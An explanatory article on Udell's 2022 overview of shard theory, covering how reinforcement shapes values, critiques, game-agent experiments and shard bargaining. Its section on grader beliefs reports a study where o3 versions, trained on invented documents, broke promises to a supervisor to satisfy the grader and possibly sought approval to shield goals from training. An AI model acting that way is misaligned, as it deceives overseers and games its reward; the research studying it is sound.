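# David Udell's "Shard Theory: An Overview" and the early versions of shard theory

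## The August 2022 post and the ideas it builds on

Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to. It studies what systems that learn from reward come to care about through training. David Udell posted the first public overview of the theory, *Shard Theory: An Overview*, on 11 August 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research first appears. According to Udell, such a system acquires many separate influences on its decisions, which he calls shards, rather than coming to care about reward as such. Each shard becomes active in situations like those where it earlier led to reward.

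Udell wanted a theory that could predict which values a neural network would learn from a given course of training. He asked the same question about people. In his view, the neocortex, the brain's large outer sheet, is a network trained by rewards from simple circuits deep in the brain. The question matters for alignment because designers choose an AI system's rewards but can't directly write in its values. If rewards shape values in a regular way, researchers can study how this happens in small systems and use what they learn to choose better rewards for large ones. Udell thought that experimenters could already test some of shard theory's predictions on existing agents. He also listed facts about human psychology that the theory failed to explain and that might refute it.

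### Reward, values and shards

Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy a room. Whenever the robot drops litter into the bin, the person presses a button, which triggers a change in the neural network that controls the robot. (The example adapts one from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).) This is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, a signal follows some of its actions, and the resulting changes make similar actions more likely in similar situations. Udell calls the signal "reinforcement" and confirmed to a reader that he means the same thing by "reward". He uses "reinforcement schedule" to mean the pairing of situations with reinforcement events. Here, it pairs litter landing in the bin with a press of the button.

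By the time the button is pressed, the robot has recognised a can, rolled towards it, gripped it, and perhaps wobbled on one wheel. Credit assignment determines which of the computations behind these steps the signal strengthens or weakens. In artificial networks, the training algorithm assigns credit, usually by adjusting all the network's connections slightly to make the rewarded actions more likely. Udell supposes that the brain has a cruder, inborn rule.

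The robot also needs a world model, a learned internal representation of its surroundings and what its actions would do. Button presses are too rare for it to learn one from them. Udell therefore expects the most capable systems to rely on self-supervised learning as well, in which a system predicts what it will observe next and corrects itself when the observation arrives. The robot might predict what its camera will show after a turn, much as a person might guess what lies at the edge of their vision before looking at it.

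A proxy is something that correlates with reinforcement in training and that the agent may come to pursue for its own sake. For the robot, proxies include litter in the bin, a bare floor and the trainer's smile. Robots that pursue different proxies can behave much the same in the training room but differ off-distribution, meaning in situations unlike those in training, such as a room with no bin or a trainer who never smiles.

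A utility function is a single consistent ranking of outcomes that an ideal agent would act to maximise. A robot with a utility function for binned litter would judge every plan in every room by that one standard. Quintin Pope, who started the shard theory programme with Turner, contrasted the theory with this picture in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). People sometimes hide a packet of Oreos from themselves. Someone who attached one fixed utility to eating an Oreo and another to being fit would have no reason to do this, because they would weigh the two and act. Pope's explanation is that the desire for the biscuit is active mainly when the biscuit is in view, so the influences that are active at calmer moments can keep it from being activated. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that as a vegan he turns down meat on a menu because of an abstract principle. Pope thought this unusual,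 but he also allowed that a person's own current thoughts can be the context that activates a shard. This widens the theory considerably and makes it harder to predict which shards should be active when.

The overview defines shards as computations that steer behaviour and that only certain inputs activate. The simplest ones are subshards, such as "if litter is in front of me, grip it", and a typical shard chains many of them together. In a shorter note on LessWrong, Udell gave much the same definition, "a contextually activated behavior-steering computation", and suggested picturing a shard as a circuit of neurons that positive reinforcement makes more durable and negative reinforcement weakens. He then counted anything that changes a shard's strength in this way as reinforcement. Read literally, that makes it true by definition that reinforcement strengthens shards, so the empirical claims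 must be about which events have this effect and which shards they produce.

"Value" is a broad word in this literature. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain's learning systems with AI in mind, commented under Udell's post that "desires" or "preferences" would fit the usage better. Defenders replied that by "value" shard theorists mean any learned mechanism in a person's head that makes them favour something, whether or not they would endorse it. One defender gave the example of someone who became reluctant to take COVID tests after a positive result led to lonely isolation. The same commenter granted that such a broad definition has a real drawback. A reader who takes "human values" to mean considered moral commitments will misread much of what Udell says.

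### The two views Udell opposed

On one rival view, a trained agent always pursues reinforcement. The tidying robot would then care about button presses, and about litter only as a means to them. Once it understood the button, it would try to press it. The standard textbook definition encourages this view by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward signal.

The other rival view is that training leaves the agent with a single goal, which is a more or less random proxy. The robot might have ended up caring only about a bare floor, which it could achieve by sweeping the litter under the carpet. In both this view and the first, the agent has only one goal, which makes it easy to describe as a maximiser.

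Udell regards both as poorly supported. He expects training to leave an agent with many proxies, each with some influence on its behaviour. The three views predict different behaviour in a new room where the button, the bin and an untidy patch of floor lie in different directions. A reward-seeker heads for the button, and an agent with one proxy heads for that proxy. An agent made of shards should be drawn toward several of these, and should sometimes give up progress toward one to get another. Udell's group planned a similar test with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player collects a coin. They would train an agent on the game, change the surroundings, and see whether it pursued only coins, a few of the features that had accompanied coins, or all of them. They predicted that it would pursue all of them, and said that finding an agent that valued only coins would come close to refuting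 the theory.

### Team Shard and the posts of July 2022

Udell wrote the overview in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. His mentor was John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Udell belonged to a group that called itself Team Shard. Its core members in the programme were Udell, Pope and Michael Einhorn, and other collaborators were more loosely involved. Pope was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Turner, the most prolific writer on the theory, was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The group planned to explain the theory and record its predictions, then test them on reinforcement learners, and eventually look for learned values inside language models. Udell thought the theory could apply to language models because he treats supervised learning, where a model learns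 from a fixed set of examples, as the special case of reinforcement learning in which the model's outputs don't affect what it sees next.

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) had already published much of the groundwork in *Shard Theory*, a sequence of linked essays begun that July. In an essay posted on 14 July, Turner and Pope argued that alignment researchers should first study how people form values, because humans are the only general intelligences known to develop values that other humans can live with.

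Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) had appeared a week earlier. Turner argues that genes cannot directly make a person fear death, because the concept of death forms during life, at no predictable place in a cortex that probably starts out random. Genes do fix the wiring of the senses, so they can attach circuits there. They could, for instance, build a detector into the visual pathway that releases reward at the sight of a cute face. On this argument, complex values must grow out of fairly simple inborn rewards together with learning.

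Udell adopts almost all of this argument. In his account, inborn reward circuits are "blind" to what a person is thinking and respond only to simple sensory signals such as sugar on the tongue. The argument's weak point is the step from "genes cannot locate the concept" to "genes cannot influence it". A later reviewer of Turner's genome essay argued that control circuits evolved long before the cortex, and that the newer regions learn partly by predicting the older ones' signals. The thought of an armed stranger would then set off inborn fear circuits without any gene having to locate the concept. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the genome's access extends to abstract concepts. He had put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of mental event at 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation with the researcher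 Richard Ngo, and lowered it to 3 at the end of August 2022. Turner held his view confidently, though neither side had offered much direct evidence.

The post's other main source was Turner's essay on reward, published on 25 July. Turner argues that when someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers credit assignment, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the shop is nearby and that the friends are good company. Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person does not come to care mainly about reward. In the same way, button presses strengthen the tidying robot's litter-related computations. When the robot later discovers what the button does, its training has given it no reason to press the button.

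Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that this selection equally favours whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. So the fact that an agent was selected for reward does not show that it seeks reward. How often reward-seekers do arise remains open, and Turner accepted that some people care strongly about reward and that many care about it a little. He also said that he had not analysed agents that begin as language models. This is a serious gap, because a language model has been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement training starts, so it already has thoughts about reward that credit assignment can strengthen.

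Turner later narrowed the essay's claims twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, at least as a general truth about policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms. The revised text says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Udell's overview uses the older wording throughout. In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses "model-free" methods, in which an agent learns what to do without planning through a learned model of its environment. Byrnes, in his comment on the overview, classes human learning as model-based. Turner's original text said that the main lessons should carry over to model-based systems, but applying them to people, Udell's chief example, needs a separate argument.

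### Priority, confidence and first reactions

Udell was the first to publish the theory as a whole, under its name and with its vocabulary. LessWrong's topic page *Shard Theory* (2023) dates his overview to 11 August 2022 and *The shard theory of human values*, the fuller essay by Pope and Turner, to 4 September. But drafts of the later essay had circulated for months, and Udell thanks Pope, Turner, Byrnes, Charles Foster and Logan Smith for feedback. Turner credits conversations with Pope for the central insights of the genome and reward essays. The overview is therefore best read as an early report on shared work by a member of the group who sometimes put things in his own way, most clearly when he treated shards as negotiators.

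The post is more confident in its introduction than in its conclusion, a mismatch that Byrnes noticed. In the introduction, Udell writes of "confident predictions" and a steady stream of experiments that would yield better and better alignment. In the conclusion, he writes that the attempt is "probably not going to pan out", but justifies the work by saying that few people had explored the question and that the competing answers had little support. Another commenter objected to the phrase "if shard theory is true", arguing that a research programme can't be true, and asked for separate hypotheses that could each fail. Udell conceded that his phrasing had been sloppy.

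A more sympathetic reader defended the theory against the suspicion that it can explain anything, arguing that shards should activate in situations that resemble those where reinforcement built them. People obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, but it would count against the theory if they became equally deferential around chihuahuas. The theory does rule that out, but so would most theories of learning.

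The same reader warned that the overview went a little too fast for newcomers and called it closer to "shard theory 201" than to an introductory course. The sentence the reader singled out as difficult contains one of the post's main predictions, that simple agents take on many proxies for reinforcement because they never face tasks one at a time.

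## How Udell says reinforcement creates many values

### From a lollipop to a shard

Udell's *Shard Theory* describes how a shard grows in a baby. At birth, the baby has reward circuits, a few brainstem reflexes, and a neocortex whose computations are random, so his movements are mostly random too. Eventually a lollipop ends up on his tongue, and the sugar sets off a reward circuit.

That circuit contains no representation of lollipops, so it can only strengthen some of what the neocortex was just doing. Udell first guesses that it strengthens the computations that differ from those active a moment earlier. These gain "staying power", meaning they are more likely to run again when the same inputs return. Suppose one of them moved the baby's hand towards a bright red disk in the middle of his view. The next time he sees a red lollipop, he is a little more likely to reach for it. If reaching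 for red disks tends to bring sugar, each success strengthens the computation again, and the baby acquires a subshard.

This subshard is useful only when a lollipop is already close. One day the baby happens to cry, and someone brings a lollipop near enough to trigger the reaching. When the baby then tastes sugar, crying and reaching both grow stronger because both were active shortly before. The baby now has a larger shard that can start when no lollipop is in view. At this stage the shard is a string of habits, each of which tends to produce the situation that triggers the next, and it involves no planning.

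A computation that responds to red disks needs some part of the network to detect red disks. Udell concludes that a shard can form only around a concept the network already represents. A baby with no concept of money can't acquire a shard for money, even if he often gets a sweet after coins change hands. Someone who wants an agent to value a thing must therefore make sure the agent can recognise it before rewarding the agent for it.

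Shards may share feature detectors or have their own. If they share all of them, every shard uses the same world model. A shard with its own detectors has its own way of dividing up the world, which affects behaviour only after something activates that shard. Udell leaves open how much shards in the brain share their detectors.

### Why Udell expects many proxies and few tics

Udell also suggests a slightly more definite rule for credit assignment, which is to reinforce the changes in everything that ran over the last 30 seconds, minus what ran just before. He offers it only as an example of something simple enough for genes to build. Thirty seconds can't be right for every kind of reward, since nausea puts people off foods they ate a few hours earlier. But Udell's argument requires only a crude rule with a wide window, and a longer window would include even more computations.

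To get a lollipop, the baby has to notice it, crawl, grip, and perhaps attract a parent's attention, and all of this falls within the window. The mix of tasks and the setting also change from one occasion to the next. Udell infers that every proxy the baby can represent will gain some lasting influence if it brings even a little extra reinforcement.

Random twitches also fall within the window, so why don't people end up with many tics? A toy calculation, with numbers that are not Udell's, illustrates the reasoning. Suppose there are ten rewards and ten penalties, and a computation gets +1 each time it is active before a reward and −1 each time it is active before a penalty.

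| Computation | Active before a reward | Active before a penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the red disk | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| Crying | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Random jerk of the arm | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Crying leads to sugar much less reliably than reaching does, but it is still reinforced on balance. The jerk gets no net reinforcement because it precedes penalties as often as rewards. Over only a few events, luck could leave the jerk slightly reinforced, and Udell thinks occasional tics arise this way. Such a tic stays a rote movement because it never brings reward reliably enough for other subshards to build up around it.

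The calculation scores each computation separately, so crying gets its +4 whether or not reaching already gets the sugar. In many learning algorithms, once one behaviour earns the reward, others gain less. Udell expects every useful proxy to survive, but that depends on this competition being weak.

He limits the prediction to simple agents. He also draws an encouraging corollary from it, that getting an agent to pick up one particular value shouldn't be hard, because the value only has to add to reinforcement during training. The other proxies that come with it are harder to control. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to training that rarely includes situations where a proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior. It proposes picking training situations where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, since these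 will include such situations for as long as the agent ignores the intended goal. On this view, the number of proxies depends on the designer's choice of situations as well as on how crude the credit assignment is.

### The puzzle of learning from old mistakes

Udell admits that people seem to get better at credit assignment as they age, which fits his account badly. For example, a woman of forty may realise that something she often says to her sister is cruel, and stop saying it, although nobody has punished her for it. If her inborn reward circuits cannot detect her new understanding, as Udell holds, something other than reinforcement must have weakened the habit.

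Udell's tentative answer is that shards might influence which thoughts enter self-supervised learning, and so strengthen themselves or weaken their rivals. For example, a person might avoid a thought so that it can't gain strength by correctly predicting what comes next. Udell calls this underexplained. A reader asked whether the puzzle was just another case of people avoiding situations that would strengthen a bad habit. Udell replied that he meant cases where thinking alone changes a value on the spot. He added that perhaps he should deny that this ever happens, but that he was unsure.

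Byrnes's model of the brain offers a more promising answer. *Two subsystems*, part of a series he last revised in January 2026, separates a learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and learns from scratch, from a much smaller steering subsystem, which is mostly inborn. In his model, learned predictors called "Thought Assessors" connect the two. Each one takes in the current thought and predicts one signal that the inborn circuits can use, such as whether to salivate. When food arrives, the inborn circuits send the correct signal, and the predictor adjusts to match it. After enough meals, reading a menu makes the mouth water. In the same way, the inborn circuits could react to the woman's memory of her remark as soon as she saw it as cruel, because they would receive a summary of the thought.

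When commenters raised this model under Udell's post, he kept to his view. Another shard theorist conceded that the group had written only about rewards for behaviour, because it had lacked a good account of learned prediction until very recently, but thought that Turner's argument about the genome still held. The salivation predictor has no information about whether its owner is reading a menu or remembering a dinner, and it is hard to see what inborn signal could represent something like deception. This is a good objection to the idea that genes specify complex values, but it doesn't much weaken Byrnes's answer to the puzzle, which requires only that inborn circuits react to a summary.

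Turner suggested that people start with a crude inborn version of credit assignment and learn a sophisticated one, and that learning systems in general would tend to do the same. That would explain why credit assignment improves with age, but he did not say in his comment how the learning works. Another commenter doubted that it improves with age at all. He or she guessed that a 40-year-old would do no better than an 18-year-old at working out what causes what in an unfamiliar computer game, and that older people's advantage comes from knowing more about the world. This guess would be easy to test, but the commenter cited no experiment.

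The exchange exposed a wider gap in the theory. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* compares the theory with psychological and neuroscientific research on learning, and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make human value learning less tied to particular contexts than the theory implies. The woman's change of heart looks like an example, since she may revise her behaviour in many settings at once.

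### Minecraft, CoinRun and text adventures

Team Shard looked for evidence in artificial agents, where credit assignment is at least known. Its first case was an agent that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. At its best, the agent could make a diamond pickaxe in four minutes. In normal play, the quickest route to the pickaxe includes steps such as chopping wood and making simpler tools, so one can't tell from watching the agent play whether it values those steps for themselves.

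Karolis Ramanauskas had already run a more informative test by giving the agent a full stack of diamonds at the start. The agent began punching trees and making basic tools instead of going straight to making as many diamond pickaxes as possible. Udell's group welcomed this as a sign that the agent had come to value the intermediate steps, but also pointed out two confounds. OpenAI had given the agent smaller rewards for those steps, so they did not merely happen to accompany reward. The agent was also not very clever and may simply have been blundering. In addition, a diamond pickaxe needs a wooden handle and a crafting table, so even an agent that valued only diamond pickaxes would have to start with a tree, and only the unnecessary tools count as evidence for the theory.

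The Minecraft model was also hard to run and harder to retrain, so the group turned to its bet that a CoinRun agent would value all the proxies for coins. The experimenter could move some proxies much closer to the agent than others to see which ones it would make a detour for.

By August 2022 the group had an agent that played CoinRun well. But in a well-known earlier experiment, an agent trained on the game had already learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, and it did not collect the coin when the coin was somewhere else. Udell acknowledged that the group hadn't taken enough account of this result when planning. Repeating the experiment would have been only a start, since the group wanted to map how different training conditions lead to different values. It decided it could learn more about this from language models trained by reinforcement to play text adventures, so it switched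 to those. No results from the text-adventure work seem to have followed.

One reader questioned whether such tests could reveal much about the theory. Most machine learning researchers already expect weak agents to follow rough rules that worked in training. If shard theory is wrong, this reader argued, it will be because smarter agents drop their early proxies and aim at something else, and agents that play CoinRun may be too simple to show this. Answering a related question, Udell said the group expected that a few facts about an agent's training would be enough to predict which goals it would learn, whereas most alignment researchers expected little regularity. This claim is more distinctive than the claim that agents learn proxies, and researchers can test it on simple agents.

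### The cheese maze and later game studies

The best-known experiment in this line comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner. They studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned almost the same reward. Mini and colleagues then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, and examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

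The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the number of steps needed to walk there. This suggests that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, much as the sight of a lollipop does in Udell's story. Over a dozen networks with different training regions gave mostly similar results.

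The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels at one point in the network tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid over the maze. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, against 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network often sent the agent to a spot the researchers had chosen. Moving the real cheese worked better, so there must be other cheese-tracking circuits that they hadn't found.

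This is good evidence that one network can pursue two goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues. It is weaker evidence for Udell's full prediction, because the experiment offered the agent two proxies rather than every proxy it could represent, and the three distances removed only a little over a third of the prediction errors.

A later project at the University of Cape Town applied the method to a game with more objects. In *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, the agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. When the experimenters removed all the locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it still collected the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time. This is a cleaner version of the Minecraft test, because the keys serve no purpose without locks. The internal findings fit shard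 theory less neatly. The same channels handled all the objects, at different levels of activity, so if shards exist in this network, they are not separate pieces of it. Adding a constant to every number in one layer made the agent go for the green key 94 per cent of the time.

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) came from the same mentoring programme as Udell's post. The agent was a network of about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The researcher first looked for explicit representations of the agent's current goal and found none. The contents of the game screen predicted the agent's next action about as well as the network's activity did. The researcher had more success retraining copies of the agent on narrow rewards, such as killing cows or making torches, and then transferring only the weights that had changed most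 into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original agent perform as well as the retrained copy. When given two sets of weights at once, it mostly pursued both goals.

The write-up compares these weights to shards because they seem to produce immediate reactions to a situation rather than long-term plans. But the retraining may have created the tendencies it was supposed to reveal, and the researcher considers the results inconclusive.

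### Predicting values from training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to Udell's hypothesis about structure. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then retrained many of them on a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They analysed 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

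Values from the first stage of training usually survived the second, even when they no longer helped. An agent that had trained on more features went on to pursue more kinds of object. Both findings fit Udell's account. But shape generally mattered more than colour, and an agent's existing values made it harder to form new ones. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and learning slows to a stop as that sum approaches a fixed level.

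Suppose the level is 6 and all features learn at the same speed. An agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross ends up with 3 for red and 3 for cross. It then trains on a black cross. The shape already supplies 3 of the 6, so colour and shape split the remaining 3, which brings cross to 4.5 and black to 1.5. Red stays at 3. Without the earlier training, black would also have reached 3. The toy calculation about the baby leaves out this competition. A proxy can accompany every reward and still gain little if the agent already values something else that accompanies those rewards.

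The full model lets features learn at different speeds and affect one another. With 57 fitted numbers, it predicted the preferences of 298 agents well. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. So the kind of structure Udell hoped for exists, at least in small maze-solving networks of a single design.

The study gives less support to the idea that values depend on context. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of comparisons. But each comparison pooled 100 mazes with different layouts, which would average out the effect of distance that Mini and colleagues found.

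### When a model learns about its grader

Unlike these game-playing agents, language models have a concept of reward, which makes them the hardest test of Udell's opposition to the reward-seeking view. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They tested whether the model acted on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

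They changed those beliefs by training two copies of each version on invented documents, including news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. Copies of an early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when they believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent when they believed that it rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

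Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task about falsifying records. They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

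A shard theorist can accommodate this finding. Højmark and colleagues treat the reward process as one proxy that a model may learn, and they stress that a model may seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. But Udell presented the reward-seeking agent as an alternative to his theory, and an agent that learns to care about the grader in most situations that matter would be hard to distinguish from a reward-seeking one. The experiment also doesn't show why the model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other goal from further training, and its behavior in this test would be the same in both cases.

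## Bargaining between shards, moral reflection and partial alignment

### A law school, heroin and a bar

Udell describes a baby's shards as chains of habit without strategy. He thinks this changes as the child grows up. A person's shards together make up most or all of the neocortex, so the largest can become quite intelligent, with detailed world models and many triggers. *Shard Theory* treats these large shards as players in a negotiation. Each can act only through its connections to other shards, the body's movements and self-supervised learning, and its interests partly conflict and partly coincide with those of the others. Shards too simple to plan don't negotiate, and the more intelligent ones work around them.

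In Udell's main example, a student turns down an offer from a top law school. The career it leads to would pay well and so help with much of what she wants, but she dislikes an egotistical streak in herself and expects the school to make it worse. According to Udell, the school would repeatedly reinforce her egotistical shard, and her other shards foresee this and steer her away while they still outweigh it. They thereby prevent value drift, a change in what she cares about. He thinks her choice would be puzzling if she had a fixed utility function, since a career would then be only a means to fixed ends.

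He explains in the same way why most people avoid heroin. They know that the drug would be intensely rewarding, but they can also see that a strong heroin shard would leave their other values with little influence. Someone who pursued reinforcement for its own sake should want the drug.

Udell also describes people who alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. He suggests that a coalition of shards restrains an alcohol shard by avoiding anything that might activate it. When the person encounters a drink anyway, the alcohol shard activates and takes over. He sees this pattern as the result of shards negotiating badly.

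### Would any planner do the same?

One commenter replied that the law school and heroin cases count against reward-seeking but don't favour bargaining over several other explanations. An agent that can foresee losing its goals usually has a reason to prevent the loss, because its later self would stop working towards them. For this reason, even a person who cared only about curing malaria would refuse heroin.

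The commenter imagined shards that are each too simple to strategize. One might contain a piece of a world model learned while crawling, and another might do the search for the right word during speech. Reinforcement could combine such pieces into a single planner whose goal is a jumble of thousands of old proxies. This planner would turn down the law school without any negotiation among its parts.

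The objection seems right. Udell was drawing a contrast with an agent whose utility function can't change, and that agent would have nothing to fear from law school. But even an agent with a single utility function would have good reason to protect it if experience could change it.

The drinking case is harder to explain this way, since a planner with one stable set of goals wouldn't keep switching back and forth. But the case mainly supports the claim that different situations activate different influences. The sober coalition shuts out the alcohol shard, then at the bar the alcohol shard shuts out the coalition, and neither gives anything up in exchange. A bargain would look more like a rule of two drinks on Saturdays, which the drinker keeps to in the bar because breaking it would mean losing the Saturday drinks.

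Udell also writes that grown shards are clever enough to scheme against one another. A shard has to hide its plan to outwit another. Udell leaves open the possibility that all shards use the same world model, which would make hiding a plan difficult because a prediction available to one shard would be available to the rest.

### Observations that would show bargaining

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to make such claims testable by giving each shard a number of bids in each context. In its example, one shard favours eating doughnuts and another favours being thin.

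| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

Even this small model needs rules that the theory doesn't supply. With doughnuts in both rooms, for example, the doughnut shard gets 15 bids if bids add up and 50 if they multiply. In the comments, the post's author said that such a model of a particular agent would be disproved if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's behaviour, or if the function did no better than a list of every situation and the move made in it.

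This is a reasonable test of whether context matters, but an agent could pass it without bargaining if its shards made fixed bids and no concessions. The post leaves it to experiments to determine whether shards know one another's plans or can commit to deals, and it suggests that existing game-playing agents may be too simple to make commitments.

A test of bargaining should look for concessions that depend on getting something back. Suppose an agent has a shard for coins, active in blue rooms, and a shard for gems, active in red rooms. In a blue room, it can give up one coin to make three gems appear in a red room later. The experimenter runs two versions of the game with the same total supply of coins and gems, but the red rooms offer the reverse trade in only one of them. An agent with one fixed utility function should respond to the blue-room offer the same way in both versions. An agent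 whose shards bargain should accept it only in the version with the reverse trade, where the gem shard can repay the coin shard.

It would also be informative if an agent gave up something small to have a coin toss decide between two options. Nash bargaining selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that parties who bargain this way can prefer a random mixture to any definite option, whereas an expected-utility maximiser always finds some definite option at least as good. If the choice is between all coins and all gems, either option leaves one shard with 0, so the product is 0. A fair toss gives each shard an expected gain of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. An agent that gave something up for the toss would be hard to describe as maximising a fixed utility function. Udell's overview doesn't propose such a test.

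### Moral reflection as a search for one rule

Udell also uses bargaining to explain why people reflect on their values. Shards that negotiate well might look for a single policy that each of them will follow when active. The policy has to give every capable shard what it wants in the situations where that shard is active. Udell calls what the policy prescribes elsewhere "undetermined and unimportant". He compares this to testing moral theories against intuitions, and adds that people have so far failed to find a theory that agrees with all their intuitions. The topic page that Udell and Noosphere89 wrote with others is more guarded, calling negotiation a potential explanation of such value changes and of akrasia (acting against one's better judgement).

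A small example shows how much such a rule would settle. Suppose a person may face three situations, with two possible actions in each:

- A friend has told them a secret, which they can keep or reveal.
- A child is drowning in front of them, and they can help or walk on.
- A child they will never meet has malaria, and they can pay for treatment or keep the money.

Three yes-or-no choices give eight possible policies. A loyalty shard requires keeping the secret, and a compassion shard, which activates only at the sight of a suffering person, requires helping the drowning child. The two remaining policies differ only in whether to help the distant child, and on Udell's account the shards have no reason to prefer either.

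Yet philosophers have argued about the distant child for half a century, since Peter Singer compared the two children and concluded that both have a claim to help. Much of moral philosophy concerns cases like this, where people's intuitions are weak or absent. Udell's account describes quite well how people test theories against familiar cases, but it leaves out how they then apply those theories to new cases, which is often the purpose of having a theory.

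The example also leaves unclear why the shards would search for a rule, since each already determines behavior in its own situation. They would have something to bargain over if the secret were that the friend had left a child in danger. Loyalty and compassion would then be active together and favor different actions, and no policy would satisfy both.

People sometimes settle such conflicts by overruling an intuition. Byrnes mentioned in his comment that people "bite the bullet" in thought experiments, accepting a theory's verdict against their intuition. Udell could say that the losing shard was too weak to block the deal, but he would need a way to measure its strength beforehand.

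Reflection may also change what a person values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models reflection as refinement, in which agents come to represent their options and values better, and shows that refinement can sometimes dissolve apparent conflicts. If the student found that she disliked her contempt for others but not her ambition, she might see a way to go to law school after all, without trading anything away.

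### A small share of the future

Udell's hope for AI rests on the same picture. If training gives a system a few shards for human values among many alien ones, those shards will become much more intelligent as the system does, and they can bargain on people's behalf. Udell argues that even a small share of the outcome would be worth a great deal, because a superintelligent system might control everything humanity could ever reach. On this view, designers don't need to align the system perfectly, and each improvement in training increases humanity's expected share.

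Whether a small influence brings a small share depends on how the shards combine. Let *x* be the fraction of all resources that goes to what the human-value shards favour, and give those shards a weight of 0.01. If every shard's utility is linear in resources, so that each extra unit is worth as much as the last, the system maximises

0.01*x* + 0.99(1 − *x*) = 0.99 − 0.98*x*.

This is highest when *x* is 0, so the human-value shards get nothing. If utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, the system maximises

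0.01 ln *x* + 0.99 ln(1 − *x*).

The maximum comes where 0.01/*x* = 0.99/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.01. The human-value shards get 1 per cent.

Udell writes that shards that negotiate perfectly would together resemble an agent that maximises a blended utility function, with one term per shard. If the blend is a weighted sum and the utilities are linear, his argument fails even when the human-value shards survive.

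Philosophers have studied the same problem in people torn between moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explored treating the decision as a bargain between parts of the person, each committed to a different theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, developed a version that yields proportional shares. They consider a donor with 60 per cent confidence in a theory that favours deworming and 40 per cent in one that favours soup kitchens. Each theory rates its own cause five times as valuable per dollar as the other. Maximising the average value, weighted by confidence, sends every dollar to deworming. In their model, each theory instead starts with a share of the money proportional to the donor's confidence in it, and the split changes only if a deal would be better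 by both theories' standards. No such deal exists here, so the donor splits the money 60 to 40.

Bargaining can therefore protect a minority of shards that would get nothing under a weighted sum. In a version of Nash bargaining that uses the shards' weights as exponents, the system maximises *x*^0.01 × (1 − *x*)^0.99. The logarithm of this product is the formula above for logarithmic utility, so the human-value shards again get 1 per cent, even though their utilities are now linear.

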